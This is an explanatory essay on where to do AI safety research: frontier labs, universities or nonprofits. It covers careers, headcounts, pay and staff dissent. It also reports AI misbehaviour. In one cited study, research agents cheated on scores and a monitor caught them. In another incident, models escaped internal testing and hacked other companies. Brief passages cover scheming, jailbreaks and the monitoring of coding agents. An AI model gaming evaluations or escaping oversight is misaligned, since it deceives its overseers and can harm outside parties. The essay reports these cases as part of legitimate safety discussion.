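# Universities, Frontier AI Labs and Nonprofits as Places to Do AI Safety Research

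## The three kinds of employer and what each offers

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. It covers alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out how the calculations inside a model produce its behaviour) and testing models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks. *AI safety technical research*, a career review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good through their work, lists AI companies, universities and independent nonprofits as the three main settings for this research.

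The most important companies for AI safety research are the frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Among universities, the University of California, Berkeley hosts the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and MIT has its Algorithmic Alignment Group. Independent nonprofits do research or evaluations outside companies and universities, with funding mainly from donors or governments. They include METR, which assesses whether new models could pose catastrophic risks, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep a powerful system from doing harm even if it is unsafe. Governments are a fourth option. The UK AI Security Institute does its own research on the risks of advanced AI and advises policymakers.

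People who compare these employers rely on a few terms. Compute is the computing power needed to train, run and study AI models. Model access means what a researcher can do with a model, which ranges from typing prompts and reading the replies, as any customer can, to reading and retraining the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep the weights of their strongest models private. Counterfactual impact is the difference a person makes compared with what would have happened without them. It may be small for someone who takes a valuable post that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled.

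### An ordinary job in each place

At a frontier lab, managers and senior researchers set the agenda, and a newcomer joins a team that already has an assigned area of work, which can differ a lot between teams. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI developers on safety, the Future of Life Institute asked each company to describe its safety teams. OpenAI named groups for interpretability, testing for dangerous capabilities, automating alignment research and preventing "scheming", in which a model hides its real aims while appearing to cooperate. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, described its safety centre's work as immediate product safety, which includes building filters and blocking jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). Depending on the team, a safety researcher at a company may therefore spend the year on a question about models that do not exist yet or on a filter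 that has to work by launch day.

Some safety work at frontier labs has no equivalent elsewhere, because only employees and close partners can study agents at work inside the company. For example, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it runs a system to monitor its internal coding agents, which are AI programs that write software with little supervision. The system reviews each agent's full record, including its step-by-step reasoning, and alerts staff to actions that may go against what the user wanted.

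Customers and investors pay for the research, and the company's leadership decides what to do with it, though the company's legal form can complicate this. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, the firm is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board. These arrangements affect who has the final say over a release, but they don't give individual researchers a vote on the research agenda.

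A safety project at a lab succeeds mainly by changing how the company trains, tests or releases a model, and publishing papers is secondary. Labs publish a good deal of safety research, and both OpenAI and Anthropic run public websites for their alignment work, but the company decides what goes out. How freely staff speak in public also varies. The Future of Life Institute faulted Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids a person to criticise the company. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) reported in October that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had joined public campaigns to influence AI policy.

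University professors choose their own research questions but have to find the money to pursue them. Grants come from government agencies, foundations and sometimes companies, and applying for them takes up a substantial part of the working year. Teaching, supervising students and serving the profession also take time. Sharon Li, for example, an associate professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who works on safe and reliable AI, is also programme chair of ICML 2026, one of the main machine learning conferences. Doctoral students have less freedom, since their topic has to suit their supervisor and the supervisor's grants. 80,000 Hours warns that a PhD can mean long periods of working alone with very little feedback, and that the supervisor largely determines how much a student learns and how pleasant the years are.

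Success in a university means papers that pass peer review, students who go on to do good work and, for a junior professor, tenure. Academics can publish nearly anything they find, but they have far less compute than companies do, a gap known as the compute divide. Much academic work that is useful for safety isn't called safety research. 80,000 Hours cites interpretability, backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model), which people often study without mentioning catastrophic risk.

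In a nonprofit, a director or a small senior group sets the agenda within the organisation's mission. Funders have to agree that the agenda is worth paying for, so staff depend on donors in a way that lab employees do not. FAR AI, a research nonprofit whose Berkeley office also hosts independent researchers, takes on projects that need more resources than academia can provide but are not yet ready for industry to commercialise. METR has evaluated systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. For these nonprofits, success usually means that a lab or a government adopts a method or acts on a finding. Staff can mostly publish what they like, except where an agreement with a lab covers the material. In a small organisation, they may also help with fundraising, hiring and the accounts.

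A nonprofit that tests unreleased models needs the lab's permission, and the lab sets the terms. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluators could send more queries than ordinary customers when a test required it, but still faced a cap. Other nonprofits put much of their effort into training people. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, which mostly studies policy, had 74 participants in its full-time three-month fellowship in 2025, and alumni of its programmes went on that year to places including Google DeepMind and the US Senate.

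### Ways in

The type of work matters as much as the type of employer. Empirical researchers run experiments on existing models, which takes a lot of programming. Theoretical researchers reason, often with proofs, about systems that nobody has built yet. In both, research leads propose projects and direct a team, while contributors carry out the projects. 80,000 Hours thinks that leads probably have more impact in general, but that personal fit matters more than which role someone takes.

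All three settings offer empirical jobs, but theoretical jobs are scarcer. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and some labs have a few, and 80,000 Hours thinks most theoretical contributors are probably in academia, for instance as doctoral students.

Empirical contributors usually become very good software engineers first and then learn machine learning on the job. Google DeepMind's safety team wrote that it would probably want to interview an applicant who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours and who shared the team's interests. A hiring manager at Anthropic gave the standard as being able, with a few weeks' work, to add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. Neither standard requires a PhD. As of 2023, the Alignment Research Center was open to applicants with no research background, provided they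 had creative ideas, some experience with algorithms or proofs, broad mathematical knowledge and a record of thinking hard about alignment.

80,000 Hours says Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are probably the top three companies for learning empirical research. It adds that working at a leading AI company carries some risk of doing harm, which it discusses in a separate review. It also says these jobs are hard to get because the field has too few managers to supervise more people. Preparation may take several years, though some exceptionally talented people have moved from other quantitative fields in less than a year.

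Aspiring research leads need a doctorate more often than contributors do. The vast majority of leads have one, and professors need one. Getting into a top-20 machine learning programme probably takes something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference, and many applicants spend a year or two as research assistants first. The degree then takes four to six years. People can also become leads by starting as contributors and gradually directing more of the research, which is easier at large labs where the two roles now overlap.

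80,000 Hours argues that a short timeline (an early date for AI that matches or exceeds human experts) should not do much to put people off a PhD. It says that differences between posts, and in how well they suit each person, matter more than the delay. Doctoral students can also do useful research before they graduate, and they can leave if the outlook changes. This reasoning starts from the view that AI could plausibly transform society by the end of the 2030s. Someone who began a PhD in autumn 2027 would finish between 2031 and 2033, well before then. For a reader who expects such AI within two or three years, the case for a PhD rests almost entirely on the research done as a student.

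Parts of the review are out of date. For example, it lists David Krueger's research group at Cambridge, but Krueger now works at the University of Montreal. Its descriptions of the roles are more reliable than its list of employers.

### How many people, and what they earn

Nobody has a good count of safety researchers by setting. The most detailed attempt, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that there are about 600 full-time equivalents in the technical field, twice the estimate for 2022, and another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Adding up the rows of its technical table gives about 90 people at frontier labs (40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta), about 136 in university groups and about 51 in government, nearly all at the UK AI Security Institute. The other 327 or so are at nonprofits, training programmes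 and start-ups. METR, with 31 people, is among the largest nonprofits, and most of the rest have ten or fewer.

These figures are rough. McAleese looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and made what he calls "an intuitive guess" for each organisation. He included only teams that work on safety full time, and said he might have undercounted Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One commenter put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40. Another noticed that McAleese's revisions of past years always went up, and inferred that the current total might be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

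A looser definition of safety work gives a very different number for the labs. In the Bloomberg opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimated that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives roughly 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It puts OpenAI alone at about 200, compared with McAleese's 15. The two figures most likely cover different jobs. Alignment research, attacking a company's own models to find weaknesses, and policing abusive users can all be called safety, and the column's definition is unclear.

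The narrow figure for OpenAI has some support. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left the company in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) and only about 16 remained. He described people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products.

The labs' share of the field depends on who counts as a safety researcher. McAleese counts 90 at the labs, about 15% of all technical safety researchers. Replacing 90 with 373 raises the share to about 42%, although this combines a loose count of the labs with a strict count of everyone else. The companies could resolve the question but have not. When the Future of Life Institute asked how many technical staff worked on each safety team, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams without giving numbers, and Z.ai answered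 "10+".

Pay is even harder to compare, because there appears to be no public survey from 2025 or 2026 that covers safety researchers in all three settings. 80,000 Hours uses the median for all software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area, which was $222,000 in 2020, and notes that AI jobs often pay more. It reports that nonprofits also offer competitive wages to attract good people, and guesses that universities pay less than either labs or nonprofits. That order is plausible, but the dollar figure is six years old and comes from a different occupation. Labs also commonly pay staff partly in shares, so comparing only salaries would probably understate the gap between labs and the other two.

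In a typical post, the three settings compare like this:

| | Frontier lab | University | Independent nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Most, but other teams compete for it | Least | Usually in between |
| Model access | Unreleased models, sometimes with weights | Public interfaces and open-weight models | As at a university, plus early access where a lab agrees |
| Choice of questions | Within the team's remit | Wide for professors, narrower for students | Within the mission and what funders support |
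| Freedom to speak | Subject to company rules and confidentiality | Widest | Wide, outside agreements with labs |
| Training of others | Interns and junior staff | A core duty | Varies; some run large fellowships |
| Job security | Depends on company priorities | Tenure for some, fixed terms for most juniors | Depends on the next grant |
| Pay | Probably highest | Probably lowest | Often competitive with technology firms |

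A first job does not commit a researcher to one kind of employer. Krueger, now an assistant professor, was a founding research director at the UK AI Security Institute and has founded the organisation Evitable. 80,000 Hours says technical researchers can often move into AI governance, where few people have technical training or industry experience.

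## The case for working at a frontier lab

The case for working at a frontier lab rests on being close to the systems it builds, which are the ones safety researchers most need to make safe. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, rewritten August 2024), by the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists advantages insiders may have: stronger models, more compute, better infrastructure for experiments, more information and stronger collaborators. Staff who design a company's safety policies also work alongside the people who must follow them.

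Working at a lab also shortens the path from a finding to a model that people use. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a post by a researcher about to join a lab's safety team, explains that someone at the lab has to read outside work, decide that it justifies a change of plan, and then apply it. Inside the lab, a manager is responsible for persuading the decision-makers, though this doesn't always succeed. The advantage is larger if timelines are short, because outside ideas then have less time to spread.

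In his resignation letter, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic until early 2026, counted among his successes defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and "actually putting those defences into production", as Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* reported. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, according to Global News.

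A careful company may also influence its rivals. In summer 2023 Anthropic adopted a responsible scaling policy, which ties safety measures to how dangerous its models become. 80,000 Hours thinks this led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies over the following year.

80,000 Hours gives much less weight to influence over the company's decisions. It says wanting to change a lab's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join, and that someone who argues badly for caution may make colleagues take caution less seriously. Its verdict on working at these companies is "it's complicated". It recommends jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk, such as safety research and protecting model weights from theft. It advises against most other jobs there, including sales, fundraising and making models more capable, unless the applicant has great trust in the leadership. It has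 also heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try out for other roles.

### Why Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith worked for almost seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about how AI systems might come to seek power. In November 2025 he left to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives his reasons for the move and an unusually long list of reasons against it.

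Carlsmith began with the job itself, which was to work on a document that instructs AI models how to behave. He had some sympathy with the objection that improving the document achieves little because the worst danger comes from models that disobey it. But he argued that a model could cause a catastrophe while following badly chosen instructions, that there is a grey area between obeying and disobeying, and that the content of the instructions probably affects how well training instils them. The document could also affect other risks, such as power-hungry people misusing AI. He thought his background suited him to the work, and he expected to learn how labs operate after years of writing about them from a distance.

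He then asked whether Anthropic makes the world better or worse. He guessed better, because a frontier company can do useful things that few others can, such as studying alarming behaviour in its own models and sharing the results. He thought this outweighed Anthropic's contribution to the race between companies. The industry seemed worse to him without Anthropic, although he admitted that the comparison should include whatever Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

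Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on that guess, because he based his decision on the effect of his own work. Joining a harmful company usually does harm, since an employee normally adds to what the company is already doing. But one person's work can counteract that, and Carlsmith said he knew people who were right to do safety work at companies he trusted less than Anthropic.

Some people think the priority should be stopping or slowing AI development, and that this is easier to pursue from outside the labs. Carlsmith supported a coordinated halt to developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until researchers know how to build it safely. But he argued that a halt only gives researchers time for safety work, which somebody still has to do, and that labs can help bring one about by sharing evidence of danger. He joined Anthropic even though he accepted that it might already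 employ too many of the field's safety researchers.

He conceded more than many critics claim. He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and said that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He wrote that a wiser world would not allow Anthropic or anyone else to try. The only justification he found viable was that someone else would build it anyway. One commenter said the post read as a full justification for turning down the job.

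The argument is weakest where it relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would badly hurt the business. Carlsmith himself was wary of any argument that relies on this, yet several of the actions he hoped for, such as calling for a pause or dropping out of the race, would have that effect.

### Which research needs a lab

Only some safety experiments need a lab's resources. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports one set of experiments that needed almost nothing from a lab and another that nobody outside Anthropic could have run.

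The main study tested whether AI agents could do alignment research by themselves. The researchers chose ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model, sharing their results and working for up to 48 hours. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one data-centre chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that damaged the small model's general abilities.

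Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. A monitoring system caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by rerunning an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

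For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

That result overstates the agents' advantage. The humans submitted each idea once and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is the average of six proposals. The agents' advantage over the best human proposal was only 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest, and they note that researchers at frontier labs might have produced stronger ideas.

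A university group could have done nearly all of this. The small models are free to download, Claude Opus 4.8 is a released product, and Anthropic has published the code. At the paper's figure of about $4 per agent-hour, running five agents for 48 hours costs around $960, plus chip rental. Paying 28 people $150 an hour for eight hours would cost up to $33,600. Wen, the second author, is at Berkeley.

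Chen and colleagues later had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, try to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap in simulated audits, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This experiment needed a lab because outsiders can't retrain an unfinished Claude. The team also ran week-long tests on open-weight models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, so outsiders can check whether a method works on fairly large models, but not on the one that a company is about to release.

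Unreleased models can also cause harm. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* described how models at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal testing and hacked other companies in summer 2026. Outsiders can examine an unreleased model only on the lab's terms.

A lab's total compute is a poor guide to how much its safety researchers can use. According to 80,000 Hours, several senior safety staff left OpenAI in spring 2024, citing a lack of support, and OpenAI then dissolved their team. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its compute, but the team reportedly never got it. Even when compute is available, lab infrastructure makes bigger experiments possible but small ones more annoying, according to a commenter on *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*.

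### Acceleration and replaceability

80,000 Hours calls acceleration the main reason not to work at a frontier lab. Nearly every job there helps the company build more powerful systems sooner, which leaves everyone less time to make them safe. Safety research can have this effect too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models easier to control but also more useful, and arguably sped up the whole field.

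80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, but says people disagree strongly about which work does. It also gives two reasons why faster AI progress may not always be bad. If companies hold back now while chips keep accumulating, progress could come later in a more sudden and dangerous burst. And an unusually responsible company, if one exists, might do some good by staying ahead of reckless ones.

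Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and quit in the summer of 2026, no longer believes that Anthropic's lead makes the world safer. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) argues that Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier, by giving Chinese companies better models to learn from, and by pushing OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to make models more capable at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see faster progress as desirable.

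This challenges the one justification that Carlsmith accepted, that others would build superintelligence anyway. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has an interest in believing the worst of its competitors, because trusting them would make its own speed harder to defend. In the letter, Zarkesh cites OpenAI's decision to publish how well its models predict text, a closely guarded measure of training progress, as a sign that cooperation is possible. Zarkesh concedes that OpenAI may expect to gain from a slowdown based on that measure. The disclosure weakens the claim that no rival would agree to slow down, but it is far from an agreement to do so.

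80,000 Hours finds it a weak defence of taking a harmful job, though a common one, that someone else would do it anyway. A company usually picks the candidate it expects to do the work best, so the runner-up would probably have got less done. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the labs are short of talent, in which case each recruit adds to the talent they have.

The same reasoning applies to the good a safety researcher does. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* notes that far more people want jobs on lab safety teams than the teams can hire, and that the runner-up may be nearly as good. An applicant can't fairly assume that the harm would have happened anyway while taking full credit for the benefit. The case for joining is strongest for someone who has a skill the runner-up lacks, which is roughly what Carlsmith claimed about himself.

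### Money, colleagues and what staff can say

The labs pay so well that some people find it hard to leave, and staff often have to stay for several years to receive all their shares. 80,000 Hours advises lab employees to keep enough savings, and enough friends outside the company, to be able to quit. Carlsmith planned his finances so that he would be comfortable even if he left or Anthropic's shares lost value, but admitted that some risk of bias remained.

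Anthropic's leaders seem to share the worry. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company was asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November, which should eventually make it easier for staff to sell shares and depend less on the company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its market value was about $1.76 trillion after the first day of trading and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by November 28. Staff who still hold shares therefore have a lot of money at stake in its decisions.

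Colleagues may influence a person's views more gradually than money does. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* predicts that a new employee's opinions will drift towards those of their colleagues. Carlsmith's protection was having published his views before joining, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed. He would not promise not to change his views, since his colleagues might be right.

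Working at Anthropic hasn't stopped its senior safety staff from fearing extinction. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that more senior employees tend to be more worried. But someone can stay frightened of AI and still become too ready to believe that their own company should build it. Zarkesh writes that people who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work may do harm, and recognised only after leaving how much this had affected his or her own reasoning.

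Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements. Anthropic also once had secret non-disparagement agreements, which Carlsmith called bad, but it has stopped enforcing them. He negotiated his own terms before he started. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. A junior recruit may not get the same terms.

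Lab employees can find it harder to publish critical research than to speak critically. The American Bazaar reported that Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, left OpenAI frustrated that it had allegedly become more hesitant to publish research critical of AI use. Hubinger and Marks, by contrast, criticised the whole industry in public and have so far kept their jobs.

### What staff pressure achieved in autumn 2026

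In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI development. Nolan reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's hacking incidents, partly because staff were concerned. But OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

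The clearest gains were in politics. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California on independent audits.

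It is unclear how much credit staff deserve. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said the company's policy positions follow from how quickly its technology is advancing. People close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to a public backlash and closer scrutiny of safety incidents. The most influential researchers were a small elite whom rivals would pay enormous sums to hire, and a new member of a safety team has far less bargaining power.

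Dissent also had limits. On October 1, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) identified the three as safety researchers.

Two days later David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced in The Atlantic that he had quit. He argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing products and then fixing what goes wrong guarantees regular failures, and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. OpenAI had delayed a model release over safety concerns, according to Newsradio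 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). But one delay does little to answer Robinson's complaint about the pace and culture of the whole company.

Of the three best-known people who left that season, only Robinson had a safety job. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) noted that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, was on the pretraining team. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, so his work made models more capable. He accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of irresponsibly racing towards AI that improves itself. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before any of his shares vested, which makes a financial motive unlikely. Zarkesh, the third, had worked on reinforcement learning and research infrastructure. Their departures are evidence about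 where Anthropic is heading, but they provide little evidence about whether its safety researchers can do good work.

Zarkesh credits Anthropic with making real sacrifices by giving outside evaluators a place inside the company, delaying its next major training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Carlsmith was reluctant to count on such commercially costly decisions. However, Anthropic had also dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, and it is still pursuing AI that improves itself.

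Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision and is trying to make companies compete on safety. Coxon joined the protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it went public.

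## The case for working at a university

The best-known argument for a university job is that professors train other researchers. David Krueger, who had accepted a tenure-track post at Cambridge, estimated in *AI x-risk reduction* (2021) that a professor can produce about ten new researchers in five years, while someone in industry can produce about three. Many of them would train others, so the gap should widen. Krueger called these figures a quick estimate and gave no data for them.

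Krueger also thought a professor had a better platform for advocacy. A faculty job at a leading university carries more status than a research post at a company, and many academics suspect employees of big technology firms of having sold out. Companies discourage many kinds of outspoken advocacy and are unlikely to support rules that threaten their main business. Krueger believed that radical changes in governance were probably necessary, so being able to advocate for them mattered a great deal to him. Tenure would also protect him better than any company contract.

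Some of his reasons were personal. He didn't much like coding, had more ideas than he could pursue alone, and didn't want a boss. He accepted that industry offers more resources and fewer duties outside research, and that insiders can influence how a company deploys its most powerful systems. He advised asking whether your own research or your influence on other people will matter more. He saw a strong case for concentrating on research if someone has a clear agenda, knows how it would reduce the risk, and has good reason to think the work wouldn't get far without them, but he didn't think this described him.

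The figure of ten researchers looks optimistic. Few of a new professor's doctoral students will graduate within five years, so the ten must include people who are still studying or who came for shorter projects. A commenter summarising Krueger's post for an alignment newsletter doubted that mentoring was the best way to expand the field. They thought good research that opens up new questions might attract more people, and that students can learn general research skills in any decent PhD programme. They found the advocacy argument the most persuasive. Another commenter pointed out how hard it is to get a tenure-track job at a top-20 university. Krueger replied that his own cut-off had been somewhere between the top 50 and the top 100, and that he had been willing to move anywhere.

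Many people want training in AI safety, so a professor who supervises well provides something scarce. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, said that academia "is not hurting for students" in the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. But many graduates leave for companies. Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* (2026) reports that industry employed about 63% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024, down from 77% in 2022, while academia employed about 32%. If most of a professor's safety students also join labs, much of the professor's impact will depend on what the labs let those students do. Since lab safety teams already turn away good applicants, one more graduate may add less than Krueger's count suggests.

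### Krueger's turn to public advocacy

In a September 2022 update, a year into the job, Krueger said he had the impression that large models were still clunky to work with inside the labs, and that labs favoured big group projects directed by their leaders. A commenter who answered for DeepMind said the claims about clunky models and direction by leaders were mostly false there, but agreed that projects were larger than in academia. Krueger also argued that unusual safety ideas become much more valuable when someone works them out rigorously enough for academics to accept, partly because other machine learning researchers can then build on them.

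Krueger's career since then has followed the second half of his argument more than the first. He left Cambridge in 2024 for the University of Montreal, where CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, appointed him to an AI chair in 2025. That year he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to organise the public against the race to build superintelligence. He is on leave from the university for 2026 and is not taking new students. He said in a comment on the forum LessWrong that he was working full time on Evitable.

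He had doubted for years that research would be enough. While still at Cambridge, he wrote in a profile for the Future of Life Institute that technical research might be important but was unlikely to be decisive. Evitable goes further on its fundraising page, arguing that most current safety work probably won't be enough if alignment turns out to be hard. It proposes an indefinite pause, for instance through an international agreement to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

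The same page lists Krueger's credentials among the things that set Evitable apart from similar groups, and one donor cited them as a reason for giving. That fits his claim that a professorship is a good platform. But he had to stop teaching and start Evitable to use it fully, which suggests that an ordinary academic job leaves too little time for a public campaign.

### Problems that many academics can work on

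Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, makes a different case for academia. Thousands of machine learning researchers already work in universities, and more of them might work on safety if they had well-defined problems. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, his 2021 paper with three colleagues, divides the field into four areas: making models withstand unusual or hostile inputs, monitoring them for faults and hidden abilities, getting them to pursue the right goals, and protecting the wider systems they operate in.

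In a comment on the forum post *The role of academia in AI Safety*, Hendrycks recommended the paper for its several dozen project ideas but admitted that some areas were more concrete than others. He thought honesty and proxy gaming (scoring well on a measure while defeating its purpose) were easier to start on than clarifying which values an AI system should have.

*Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts that Hendrycks wrote with Thomas Woodside in 2022, adds that researchers should choose work that improves safety without making models more capable in general. Better general reasoning, for example, might make a model more truthful but would also make it more powerful. A method counts as a safety advance only if it improves safety relative to general ability. This rule suits universities well because academics don't have to improve a product. It is harder to apply in practice, since nobody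 can be sure how others will use a published method.

The main objection is that academic incentives favour the wrong problems. One commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* argued that the need to publish pushes people towards current systems and quickly solved subproblems, and away from the central difficulties. Another wrote that simplifying alignment in a useful way may be the hardest part of the task, so a list of easy versions could mislead people about what remains. The post's author replied that some of this distortion was worth accepting, because a field without concrete problems can't measure its progress.

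The commenters used interpretability as a test case. One noted that it had been a well-defined problem for at least two years, yet Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress in mechanistic interpretability, its most detailed branch. The author replied that academics had invented SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. Both points are fair, but most alignment researchers want to detect a model's goals, and the company work is closer to that.

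Transformer reported that Hendrycks has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and allied funders, so he would not count companies' progress in this area against universities. It also reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its own work on the topic. If Hendrycks is right, academics are useful partly because they can decline to follow a fashion. But they also need supervisors and grants, and Saphra and a co-author have written that this demand has drawn some academics into the same topic.

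### The compute divide

Academics once built most of the largest AI models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) traces how this changed, using a dataset of about 650 notable models. Among the quarter of models that used the most compute for their time, academic labs produced about 65% in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams purely from industry produced about 81%. The paper excludes models that were notable only because many people used them, to avoid tilting the count towards companies.

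In 2021, teams with industry authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, reported hardware about five times as powerful as academic teams did. Around 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics, but some had about the same as a university group.

Besiroglu and colleagues worried most that powerful models would get less independent scrutiny. They examined 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models. All-academic teams released their code about 81% of the time, and the statistical analysis estimated that the rate for all-industry teams was about 32 percentage points lower. The sample is small, but later accounts from inside the labs are consistent with this finding. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers, mostly for how they would look. Researchers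 who expect a paper to fail such a review may never start the project, whereas a professor can publish unfavorable findings about a company's products without its permission.

Industry now produces over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which adds that the most capable models are also the least transparent. Industry dominates because companies spend far more than universities. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* noted that in the same week in 2024, Princeton announced it would buy 300 of Nvidia's best chips and Meta announced it would buy 350,000.

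Safety researchers rarely need to build a frontier model, so what an academic can run matters more. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions and found that a typical one could use four GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, for days at a time. The sample was small and was recruited partly through social media. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that accepted papers on large general-purpose models also used a median of four GPUs. The mean was about 46 because a few projects used far more.

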